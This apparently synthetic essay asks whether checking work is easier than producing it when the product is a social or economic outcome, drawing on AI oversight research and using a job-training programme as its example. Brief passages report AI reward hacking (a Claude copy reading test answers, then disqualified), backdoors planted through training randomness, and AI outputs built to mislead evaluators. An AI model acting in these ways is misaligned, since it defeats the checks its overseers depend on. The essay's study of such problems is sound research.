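# Is checking easier than producing when the product is a social or economic outcome?

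## What the claim means in mathematics and code

The generation–verification asymmetry is the claim that checking a candidate takes much less work than producing a good one. Generation means producing the candidate, which may be a proof, a program, a product, a plan or a policy. Verification, or checking, means finding out whether the candidate is as good as it should be. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei uses sudoku and diets to show how widely the asymmetry varies. Filling in a sudoku can take an hour, but checking that every row, column and box holds each digit once takes a minute. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but it would take years to find out whether it does a general population any good.

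Some proposals for supervising powerful AI systems depend on the claim that checking is easier than producing. If checking stays easy, people could oversee a system whose work they could never have produced themselves. Mathematics and programming provide considerable support for the claim. It is much less clear whether it holds for health, schooling, prosperity or public policy, where results arrive late and are hard to trace to a cause.

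### Problems with short certificates

Computer science has an exact version of this claim. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n², rather than exponentially, like 2ⁿ. If the problem is whether a very large sudoku grid has a solution, the certificate is the filled-in grid. Alperen Keles uses the example of prime factorization in a blog post on the limits of verifiability. Nobody knows a practical way to split a well-chosen 600-digit number into its prime factors, but anyone who has the factors can multiply them and compare the result with the original number.

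P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly from scratch. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means that for some problems in NP, finding a solution is harder than checking one, but nobody has proved it.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula built from clauses of three terms. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the formula. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved it, as The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reported. OpenAI's algorithm takes less than exponential time but more than any fixed power of the formula's size, so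 P versus NP remains open, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. If the disproof stands, the gap between the time needed to find solutions to these problems and the time needed to check them is narrower than most specialists had assumed.

A proof that P ≠ NP would not show that checking is easier than producing in general. The conjecture is about worst cases, and NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. A theorem about that class could not show that a diet or a tax reform can be checked this way.

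### Two tasks that share a name

People use "checking" to mean either confirming that an answer has one stated property or confirming that it has no flaws of any kind.

A clerk can check that a delivery route is under 500 kilometres by adding up the distances. Checking that no shorter route exists is much harder, because the clerk has to rule out every alternative, and the route itself is little help with that. Some properties of software are also much harder to check than others. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly see whether a website like Instagram works properly. This is true of whether pages load and photographs appear, but not of whether the site stores passwords safely or whether some unusual input would expose them. Security engineers look for such faults without a complete list of possible faults. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, bases an objection to the asymmetry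 on the extreme case, the halting problem.

A formal proof that a program meets its specification on every possible input is a certificate that a machine can check step by step. But somebody has to find the proof, and somebody has to choose the property that the specification states. Keles argues that automated provers will not settle correctness, because even a perfect prover does not supply good theorems about a system, and translating ordinary language into formal language can lose what the person meant.

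### What makes a task easy to check

Wei lists five properties of an easily verified task: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality ("low noise"), and the check can rank solutions by quality instead of only passing or failing them ("continuous reward"). The diet does badly on speed and noise, regardless of whether people agree about health.

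Wei concludes from the list that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He calls this verifier's law. His reasoning draws on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many answers and training shifts it towards those that score well. If answers to a task can be scored automatically, the scores can be used to train AI on it. Wei cites as evidence that AI systems have now solved most benchmarks, the standard test sets of AI research. This evidence is partly circular because, as he notes, a benchmark without the first four properties on the list would have trouble becoming popular.

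Keles offers factoring as a counterexample to Wei's law. Answers can be checked perfectly, but the check doesn't show how far off a wrong answer is, so a learner can't use it to improve step by step. He would replace "verifiable" with "verifiable progress". Wei's fifth property already covers much of this, and Wei limits his law to tasks that are possible to solve, so the two disagree less than they seem to.

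People can also create the asymmetry. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it, unless the checker has an answer key. Checking a stranger's code by reading it is slow, but a good set of tests makes the check quick. In both cases, later checks are quick because somebody did time-consuming work beforehand.

In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) set three requirements for a verifier. It must be sound, meaning that what it accepts is true or good. It must use few resources compared with generating a candidate. And it must be robust under optimization, meaning that a generator trained against it cannot systematically earn reward for false claims. This last requirement goes beyond Wei's criterion of low noise, because a check may be accurate on the candidates people ordinarily bring to it but fail badly on candidates selected for passing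 it.

Reddy M and Karmakar compared two verifiers in a small experiment. The task was to reconstruct a hidden four-step program built from six operations, and a candidate's true score was the share of eight examples on which it gave the right output. One verifier ran each candidate. The other was a simple statistical model that predicted the score from surface features, such as which operations appeared and how often. With a single random candidate, the average true score was 0.079 under either verifier. When the verifier picked the best of 2,048 candidates, the score was 0.831 if it ran the programs and 0.104 if it used the surface model. The surface model's picks improved until about 512 candidates and then got worse, while its own ratings of them kept rising. In a larger version of the experiment, the true score levelled off instead of collapsing, so the severity of the problem depends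 on the setting. They describe the experiments as deliberately small.

### Errors in the checks for code

Programming has about the best cheap checks there are, and even these go wrong in both directions.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem report and the original code, and writes a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes tests that the model never sees. OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of cases. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation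 details that a correct fix need not share. One test imported a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so many valid fixes crashed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that nobody had asked for.

The 59.4% applies only to the hard cases, but it still comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500 even if every other problem is sound. The research group Epoch AI had earlier been confident that the error rate was between 5% and 10%. OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory, so a pass might reflect recall. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

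Those are mostly cases of tests rejecting good work. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, studied the opposite error, in which tests accept bad work. It asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 296 AI-written fixes from SWE-bench Verified without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for their strictness, since they accepted only 68% of 47 human-written fixes that the projects had adopted. Some of their objections were about style and project standards. Others were more serious, because the fix broke other code or did not solve the problem.

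METR is cautious about its conclusions because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025. Its results suggest a lower rate of wrongful rejection than OpenAI's. Maintainers examined fixes that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found a valid fix for only one problem. However, the sample is small, and OpenAI had examined problems that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests would be more common. The finding about acceptance bears more directly on supervision, because passing the tests established only that a fix had a stated property, while the maintainers were judging whether to accept it.

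### Errors in the checks for proofs

Mathematics has a stricter test in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. But most mathematics exists only in ordinary prose, which other mathematicians have to check by reading. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that the correctness of research-level arguments is hard to establish without expert review.

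On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of results. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI revised fourteen more. Infobae reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the collection to prove correct or repairable. He also expects errors, some perhaps serious, and his concern is with the results that have no Lean version.

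A fatal error came to light within a day of publication, which counts in favour of checking. Other manuscripts are hard even to understand. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who saw that one of his favourite problems had been solved but could not make sense of the paper.

Where a Lean version exists, it confirms only the formal statement. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a genuine solution, so the result probably holds even though the paper gives a different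 argument. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has a similar but smaller mismatch. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper claims, but the bound is still strong enough to refute the hypothesis.

These cases also give a rough idea of how long producing and checking take. By OpenAI's own figures, reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes solution and 17 to formalize and verify it. The ratio is about five to one, not counting the time mathematicians need to read the proof. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Enter.co reports that the model found the proof on 16 October and that OpenAI had checked it in Lean by the following day. *Exponential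 Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) recorded that specialists had still not given a verdict three weeks later. Mechanical checking has become very fast, but experts still need weeks or longer to make sure that the formal statement is the one people care about and to understand why it is true.

### The same question asked of a job-training programme

Suppose a public agency pays private providers to train unemployed people. It aims to raise what the trainees earn over the next ten years. It judges each provider by the share of trainees in work three months after the course.

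The three-month placement rate is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters. The agency is the measurer, which sets, runs and revises the measures. Each provider is an optimizer, which searches for actions that score well on those measures. In other settings the optimizer might be a firm or an AI system.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking the outcome once somebody optimizes it. A provider can raise its placement rate by teaching well, but also by enrolling people who were about to find work anyway, or by arranging temporary contracts that run until just after the count. All three are measurement-passing actions, meaning they satisfy every check in force, whether or not their real outcome is good.

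Some of the loss occurs even if no provider games the proxy. Reddy M and Karmakar calculate it for the simplest case, where the proxy and the true result both follow a normal distribution and have correlation ρ. On a standardized scale, the true result equals ρ times the proxy score plus a remainder unrelated to that score. Picking the candidate with the highest proxy score does not raise the remainder on average, so the expected gain is ρ times what the agency would get by picking on the true result. If placement rate and earnings have a correlation of 0.5, choosing the provider with the highest placement rate yields, on average, half the possible gain in earnings, however many providers there are. The formula predicted poorly in their own tests outside this model. Gaming increases the loss by lowering the correlation.

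Feedback latency is the time between an action and when its true result can be known. Here it is ten years, by which time the provider may have closed or rewritten the course. The agency might therefore use placements, or earnings after one year, to estimate the ten-year figure. Such an early measurement is called a surrogate outcome, and its usefulness depends on how strong the evidence is that links it to the later result.

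The benefit may also be diffuse, spread over many people so that each person's gain is small compared with ordinary variation. Suppose the course adds $600 a year to average earnings of $30,000, and earnings differ between people with a standard deviation of $15,000. No trainee could notice the difference, although across 100,000 trainees it would total $60 million a year. An evaluator comparing randomly chosen groups with and without training would need roughly 10,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% threshold.

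That comparison group is used to estimate the counterfactual, what would have happened without the action, which nobody observes directly. A provider that opens during a hiring boom will report excellent placement results even if its course is useless, and a good provider in a recession will look like a failure.

Finally, a trainee may get a job that would otherwise have gone to an applicant who never enrolled. Placement rates, later earnings records and satisfaction surveys cover only the trainees, so none of them records that applicant's loss. This is a shared blind spot, a harm that every check in use misses. The agency could add a dozen more measures of its trainees and still not detect it.

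## The case that checking stays easier outside mathematics

People often judge work that they could not have done themselves. They choose between phones without knowing how to build one, and they manage specialists whose skills they lack. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued from cases like these in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains. He planned for AI systems to do most of the research on alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as people intend, while people focused on evaluating that research. The plan only works if the research is easier to evaluate than to do.

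Noticing the faults that matter in a refrigerator may take far less work than designing a better one, even though nobody can check for every possible fault. A counterexample to the claim has to be a case where checking is harder than producing. Leike himself gives two. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a signature is genuine, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell whether a file is an encrypted picture of a dog.

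### Games, products and jobs

Leike argues that a sport is only worth watching if spectators can tell who is winning, and only worth competing in if the best players stand out from the rest. Football has a scoreboard, and viewers of the strategy game StarCraft can compare the players' armies and resources. He admits that a chess position can be hard to judge partway through a game. But nobody has to understand a player's strategy to see who won, as he said in a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Judging a game can be much easier than playing it well, but games have rules that define winning and settle the result within hours, and a job-training programme has no such rules.

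Leike points out that comparing smartphones is far easier than building a better one, even without a referee and even on vague qualities such as how pleasant a phone is to hold. But the buyer of a phone is usually also its user, and finds out most of what matters within weeks. Leike gives nutritional supplements as an example of a product that buyers struggle to judge. Many lack the benefits or the quantity of active ingredient that their makers claim, and some contain contaminants. He blames the cost of laboratory equipment, since without it buyers can only take the pills and see how they feel. A laboratory could measure ingredients and contaminants quickly, but finding out whether the pills improve anyone's health over ten years would take the same kind of long study as Wei's diet.

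Leike argues from competition between companies that work is easier to assess than to do. Companies spend much less time assessing employees than the employees spend working. If the assessments were worthless, promotions and dismissals would be close to random, and companies that skipped them would outcompete the rest. He does not claim that the assessments are accurate, and he offers no data on whether companies that assess carefully do better. Competition would also reward assessments that pick out profitable employees, even if their work did customers or the public no good.

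### What agreement between reviewers shows

Leike calls academic research notoriously difficult to evaluate, and says that researchers over-optimize measures such as citation counts. He still finds support for the view that checking is easier than producing in an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where two independent committees reviewed the same papers. He estimates that writing a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12, roughly one-eightieth of the effort. The committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94% of the time on accepting papers for a talk or a "spotlight", the conference's top categories.

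Both percentages include agreement that would occur by chance. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers and accepted 22.7% on average. Two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would both accept 0.227² of the papers and both reject 0.773², so they would agree 64.9% of the time. The real committees agreed 77% of the time, about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time.

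The 94% agreement is almost entirely due to chance. Only about 3% of papers reached the top categories, and two committees picking 3% at random would also agree on about 94% of papers, because both would leave out nearly all of them. In the experiment, one committee picked 29 papers and the other picked 25, and they had 3 in common, compared with about one expected by chance.

Disagreement at this level does not seem unique to one year. The 2014 NeurIPS committees disagreed on 25.9% of papers. *The Review Lottery* (2026), a study of reviews at the ICLR conference from 2017 to 2025, reproduces the 2021 NeurIPS figure in a simulation.

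Reviewers still did better than chance with a small fraction of the authors' effort, which supports Leike's point. Authors didn't seem to know much more about their papers' merit, despite months of work on them. In a survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues describe, the median author put their paper's chance of acceptance at about 70%, though the conference accepted roughly a quarter of papers. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better around a third of the time.

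Agreement between reviewers does not show that they were right. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who ran the 2014 experiment, note in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that two committees that judged papers by the number of references would agree and still be wrong. They compared the 2014 scores with citations seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers the correlation was 0.051, with a standard error of 0.049, so the scores did not predict citations. Among the rejected papers they could trace, higher scores did go with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a proxy for quality, however, and a correlation is harder to detect once reviewers have removed the weakest papers. A check that catches weak work is useful to a supervisor even if it cannot rank strong work.

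Leike says the claim seems true at least for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, but leaves aside whether such papers advance knowledge. Acceptance depends on the committee's approval, much as a good placement rate depends on the agency's count. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when research tasks are loosely defined and hard to supervise, human approval of the work does not indicate that it is correct.

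Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, somebody who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to find the solution independently. The argument carries over to policy, since governments borrow pension schemes and vaccination programmes from one another instead of inventing their own. But borrowing shows only that officials found a policy convincing, and they might have copied a popular policy that had failed just as readily.

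The ratio of 80 to one also depends on the authors being human. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude that proposed and tested research ideas, each at about $22 per hour of work. Anthropic suggests that evaluation could replace generation as the main bottleneck in alignment research. If an AI system can write a paper in an hour, 12 hours of human review takes longer than the writing, so reviewers would need help too.

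### Help from people who look for flaws

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, has argued that such help is possible because confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. It is extremely hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but if somebody reports one and says which input triggers it, a second person can usually confirm it fairly easily. The checker can therefore leave the search to others and judge only what they report.

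Wentworth objected to the claim that checking is easier than producing by citing the halting problem, which shows that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Christiano replied that a customer who delegates work does not need a general method. If it is unclear whether a program stops, the customer can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. He compared this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is less than a hair over six inches, the customer can ask for a taller one instead of getting a better ruler.

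Suppose the job-training agency proposes to pay every trainee $200 a week during the course. Its staff find nothing wrong with the plan. A critic then points to trainees who receive rent support. Under existing rules, a person who gets $180 a week in unemployment benefit also gets $240 towards rent, but loses all the rent support if their other income passes $350. The new payment would raise their other income to $380, so they would lose the rent support. They had $420 a week before the course, so taking it would cost them $40 a week.

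The critic had to notice one interaction among hundreds of benefit rules to find this problem. The agency can confirm it with two of those rules and a subtraction, and can use its own records to count the trainees affected. It can then exempt the payment from the income limit and return the revised plan to its critics. The official who decides does not need to know the benefit system as well as the critic does, or to trust the critic's motives.

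Another critic might say that trainees will take jobs from applicants who never enrolled. That objection is just as easy to state, but the agency could confirm it only by comparing employment across whole towns with and without the programme, perhaps years later. Christiano's argument is strongest for flaws that a critic can demonstrate from facts already on record. Confirming a flaw is also less decisive in policy than in code. Programmers can fix a security hole, but a policy that leaves one group worse off may still be worth adopting, and the agency cannot determine from the critic's evidence how to weigh that group's loss against everybody else's gain.

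The agency learns less when critics find nothing than when they report a flaw. A reported flaw is a short proof that the plan is bad, but there is no equally short proof that no flaws are left. The agency therefore has to consider how hard its critics searched and whether they had reason to keep quiet.

In his talk, Leike extends the idea to critics whose own work is hard to check. He sorts tasks into levels. People can judge a level-one task unaided. They can judge a level-two task, such as a large body of code, with an AI assistant whose output, a list of suspected bugs, they can check unaided. For a level-three task, the assistant needs an assistant of its own, and so on. People could then accept research if it has no flaw they could confirm once someone pointed it out. Leike says one core difficulty is knowing a task's level, because an AI system might work out before its supervisors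 do which of its claims they cannot check.

### Comparing instead of scoring

A checker choosing between two options only needs to know which is better. Leike's smartphone buyers choose this way, and so did the people who helped train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model for following instructions. About 50,000 of their comparisons were enough to improve the model greatly, and nobody had to define a perfect answer or say exactly how good any answer was.

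Comparison helps because it cancels errors that affect both options equally. Cortes and Lawrence model each NeurIPS score as

score = f + b + ε

where f is the part of a paper's quality that reviewers agree on, b is how generous the reviewer is in general, and ε is the reviewer's personal opinion of that particular paper. If one reviewer scores two papers, b drops out when the scores are subtracted. In the 2014 data, however, b accounted for only 0.24 of a total variance of 2.79, or about 9%. Personal opinion accounted for 1.27, or 46%, and comparison leaves that in place.

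If two training providers work in the same town, a hiring boom raises both placement rates, so comparing the providers largely removes its effect. But if only one provider enrols people who were about to find work anyway, the comparison doesn't remove the advantage this gives it. Comparison therefore gives little protection against an optimizer that has learned to game the measure. Comparing two harmful programmes can also identify the better one without revealing that both do harm, unless one of the options is to have no programme.

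### Work done before the check

Checking also gets easier when somebody prepares for it, as with Wei's answer keys and test suites. A government can prepare to check a policy by randomizing its rollout. The training agency could randomly choose 40 of 80 districts to start the programme now, start the rest two years later, and publish in advance which earnings records it will compare. The districts that wait provide an estimate of what would have happened in the others without the programme. If the groups are large enough, checking after two years mostly means comparing two averages.

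Most of the effort comes earlier, in persuading 40 districts to wait. Preparation also doesn't make the results arrive sooner. Once the second group of districts starts the programme, they no longer show what happens without it, so a two-year delay can't provide a clean estimate of the effect on earnings after ten years.

Checks prepared in advance can work well when results come quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, out of small language models. For each behaviour, the researchers gave the agents three to five benchmarks to optimize and kept another hidden. The agents also had to describe each method in writing before they saw its results, which prevented them from inventing a justification later. In all ten cases, the method that scored best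 on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. When the agents optimized only a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. Each method took about half an hour to train, so the agents could try many, which a ministry that waits years for each result cannot do.

Checkers can also be tested in advance. In his talk, Leike recommends taking a real answer from an AI system, adding a subtle flaw, and showing evaluators either the original or the altered version at random. The researchers know where the flaw is, so they can measure how often evaluators find it, even on tasks that have no answer key. A government could add errors to draft policies to see how many its reviewers catch. An audience member pointed out that evaluators may notice signs of tampering instead of the flaw itself, which would make them look better at finding natural flaws than they are.

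### How far its holders take the claim

Leike warns that evaluating a candidate designed to mislead may be much harder than evaluating an honest one, though perhaps still easier than producing it. Go programs that play far better than any human have weaknesses that simple tricks can exploit. A malicious AI system could also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, by controlling only the random numbers used in a model's training. A reviewer who did not know about this technique would approve the code. Simpler gaming has already occurred. In Anthropic's study, one of the Claude copies was supposed to predict whether pieces of code were correct, but found that it could run them against tests and read off the answers. Anthropic detected this and disqualified the result.

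Leike also leaves open how much easier evaluation is without real-world feedback. His example is code that might contain a trap. If running it is dangerous, reviewers have to judge it by reading, and he accepts that writing new code could then be easier than finding the trap. A government deciding on a policy with ten-year effects is in a similar position, because it has to judge the plan on paper unless somebody has tried it elsewhere. *Can we safely automate alignment research* predicts that the same difficulty will affect conceptual research more than empirical research, because having people think about an argument is a relatively weak way to check it.

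The example in Leike's essay that comes closest to a social outcome is a hypothetical drug. An AI system predicts human biology well enough to design the drug but cannot explain why it works. People would have to run trials, which would miss side effects that appear very slowly. Leike's general answer to such cases is to reject work that arrives without evidence, even if it is right, and accept the loss, which for a drug would include the patients it could have helped.

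Leike's proposal is designed to avoid this situation. He lists several advantages of an AI system that only does alignment research, including that people would not need to supervise it by long-term outcomes in the real world. So he does not claim that such outcomes are easier to check than to produce. When the conversation turned to economic policy, he asked whether anyone really has a good system for figuring out what good policy is, and said he didn't know.

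Leike's more recent position depends more on preparation than on a general principle. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", even though his team's research on supervising difficult work focused on them for much of 2025. He is still more optimistic than before, partly because researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas of alignment. For other areas, he suggests writing a rubric, optimizing against it and refining it until it is hard to game. This requires people to notice where the rubric has failed, which Leike expects them to manage because they can still read and understand what a human-level AI researcher produces. If the product is a training programme, however, people might not discover that the rubric was wrong until they see the trainees' earnings ten years later.

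## The case that the asymmetry fails for outcomes in the world

Wentworth thinks checking seems easy because people mostly encounter problems already selected for being easy to check. Computer scientists form their intuition on problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check by definition. Wentworth suspects a similar selection in everyday life, where the work people can inspect is the easiest to outsource, so they find plenty of examples of successful delegation.

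### Halting programs and piles of sand

Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. A beginner can take a minute to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no general method for checking whether an arbitrary program stops.

The comparison is uneven because the producer can choose the simplest program, while the checker must handle every program anyone might write. Christiano's customer avoids this problem by rejecting programs they can't judge, just as they reject borderline piles of sand. A crude rule, such as accepting only programs without loops or recursion, is enough if a program that simple can do the job. The rule rejects many programs that do stop, but the programmer can write a simpler one that passes.

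Customers can also ask for evidence. For example, someone who has multiplied two large primes can hand over the factors, which a stranger could not practically work out from the product. Producers often have such evidence because they used it to do the work.

Wentworth answered that the real trouble comes from adversaries, who search for cases that fool the checker, including programs that look as if they obviously stop. The customer would not send such a program back, because it would not seem doubtful. Christiano expected that someone else could then point out the trick, as with a reported security hole. Wentworth countered that if some tricks were too hard to confirm even once pointed out, people would seldom know they had met one, so a lack of known examples proves little. Christiano suggested looking for milder cases, such as flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm. He had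 looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking C programs that secretly misbehave, and judged that laypeople could recognize the trick fairly quickly once someone showed them.

The contest supports Christiano's view on software, because a critic whose reasoning nobody can follow may still prove that a system is insecure by breaking into it. But nobody can demonstrate in advance that a training programme will take jobs from other applicants.

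The two also disagreed about how much a check has to catch. Wentworth said reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors. If missing one meant a death sentence, he argued, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that under the same penalty nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that delegation only requires a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

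That is a reasonable standard when results come quickly. Suppose a training provider that games its one-year contracts has a 20% chance of being caught on each. Over ten contracts, the chance that it is caught at least once is 89%. But if each check takes ten years, the provider can finish all ten contracts before the first result arrives.

### Household goods

Wentworth's later argument applies even without an adversary. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he considers purchases around his house, including a keyboard, a carpet and a refrigerator. He claims that thorough research into almost any of them would reveal faults that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't notice these faults when he bought the products, so the manufacturers had no reason to spend money fixing them.

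One of his examples is a sore neck. The height of his chair, desk and screen puts his head at an awkward angle, but he adjusts to it without noticing. The pain comes much later, and tracing it to the furniture takes some investigation. The cause is hard to identify even in this case, where the delay is short and only one person is involved.

Wentworth offers no survey of products to support the claim. He says it is very testable, but that testing it would take a lot of work because someone would have to research many different goods in depth. A reader who had studied pens in detail agreed. Another wrote that when he learns more about popular products, he mostly finds clever features he had overlooked. These two anecdotes don't establish how common hidden faults are.

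A different reply accepts that the faults exist but denies that they disprove the asymmetry. One reader pointed out that "checking is easier than producing" is a weaker claim than "checking is easy". Suppose a buyer would need 100 hours to find a refrigerator's faults and 10,000 hours to design a better one. The asymmetry holds, because checking takes 1% as long as designing. But the buyer spends only an hour in the shop, which is too short to find the faults, and so still buys a faulty refrigerator.

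The reply is correct about the logic, but a supervisor needs more than the weaker claim. The supervisor must have the resources to check and must finish before the decision. Wentworth adds that a product can have many properties that are easy to check and one important property that is not. Customers can get the easy ones by asking for them, so the hard one becomes the main obstacle. A training agency can easily buy courses with good attendance and qualified teachers, but that doesn't ensure the courses will raise earnings ten years later.

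Christiano has shown that a customer doesn't need a general method of checking when suppliers can offer work that is clearly good, or evidence that it is good. Wentworth has shown that everyday delegation is a biased sample, and that a customer's satisfaction is weak evidence that a product is good. Neither has measured how often the important properties are hard to check.

Christiano's rule also works only if some candidates are clearly good. If the ten-year effect of every training plan is in doubt, an agency that rejects doubtful plans will offer no training, and the ten-year effect of offering none is also in doubt.

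### Why a policy does not contain its own evidence

A written proof contains the evidence for its conclusion, even if readers misjudge it. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years, but the flaw was on the page from the start and a sharper reader could have found it. The text of a training policy doesn't contain the trainees' future earnings, which depend on employers, other policies and events that have not happened yet. The policy's author doesn't know the result either, so can't give a checker anything like the prime factors of a number, which can be checked by multiplying them.

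Some scientific papers are hard to check, though not as hard as social or economic outcomes. Wentworth describes reading a paper that claims a certain protein mediates inflammation during skull surgery. He could look for incompetently invented data or suspicious statistics, but he couldn't tell from the paper alone whether the result is right. Another laboratory could repeat the experiment, but nobody can rerun a country's past decade under a different policy.

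To find out whether a policy worked, an agency has to wait, collect data from many people, estimate what would have happened otherwise, and agree on what counts as good. Each step undermines at least one of the five properties that Wei lists for easily verified tasks.

Waiting to see an outcome makes checking slow. A programmer whose test fails can change the code and try again within minutes. An agency that waits ten years for each result gets four attempts in forty years, and by the fourth the labour market may have changed so much that the earlier results no longer apply.

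Many checks are hard to run at once when each needs data from many people. The training programme needed about 10,000 people in each group to detect a gain of $600 a year. If the agency has 100,000 applicants, it can test nine versions of the course and keep one group without training. The verifiers in Reddy M and Karmakar's experiment chose from 2,048 candidates. Testing that many versions of the course would take more than 20 million trainees. Telling two good versions apart takes even larger groups, because halving the difference between them quadruples the number of people needed.

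Estimating the counterfactual adds noise. Suppose all nine versions of the course are useless. If individual earnings have a standard deviation of $15,000 and each group has 10,000 people, each group's average earnings will still vary by chance, with a standard error of $150. On average, the best-looking of the nine will appear to add about $220 a year. Larger groups would reduce this error, but they would not remove bias from events that affect one group more than another, such as a new factory opening in a town where most people received the training.

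Several policies usually change at once, which makes it harder to credit a result to any one of them. Wentworth gives the example of a product that works only if all 100 workers do their part correctly. If it fails, no worker can tell from the failure whether his part was at fault. If each worker independently has a 1% chance of making a mistake, the product fails 63% of the time. Learning that it has failed raises the chance that a particular worker made a mistake from 1% to only 1.6%. A government that passes twenty reforms and then sees unemployment rise learns similarly little about any single reform.

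Two of Wei's properties are that everyone accepts the same standard for what counts as good and that the check can rank candidates by it. One course might add $600 a year to the earnings of people who were nearly ready for work, while another adds $400 for people who had been unemployed for years. Even perfect earnings data would not show which course is better, because that depends on how much weight to give each group's extra income.

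Wentworth finds the same problem in choosing a refrigerator. He cannot write down a formula for which one is best by his own long-term values. If an AI system gave him a proof that a certain refrigerator was best, he could not tell whether its assumptions about his values were correct. One of his readers notes that this differs from an ordinary hard computation, such as a counting problem, for which a programmer can at least describe a slow method that would eventually give the answer. Nobody can describe such a method for choosing the refrigerator, so a faster computer would not help.

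These difficulties don't affect every policy equally. If a town replaces a contaminated well and cholera cases fall within weeks, officials don't need a long study or a debate about values to judge the result. The difficulties also affect the producer, because anyone who sets out to produce a policy known to be good has to check it along the way. Producing such a policy therefore takes at least as much work as checking it.

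In that sense, checking is still easier than producing. But a producer can write a plausible policy in an afternoon without knowing whether it is good, and a supervisor usually has to judge it at that stage.

### A model of the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put the cost of waiting into a formula. They imagine an economy in which AI agents can do more and more of the work, and people have to check whether the agents did what was wanted. The cost of checking a task is

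c_H = w(S) · t_fb / S

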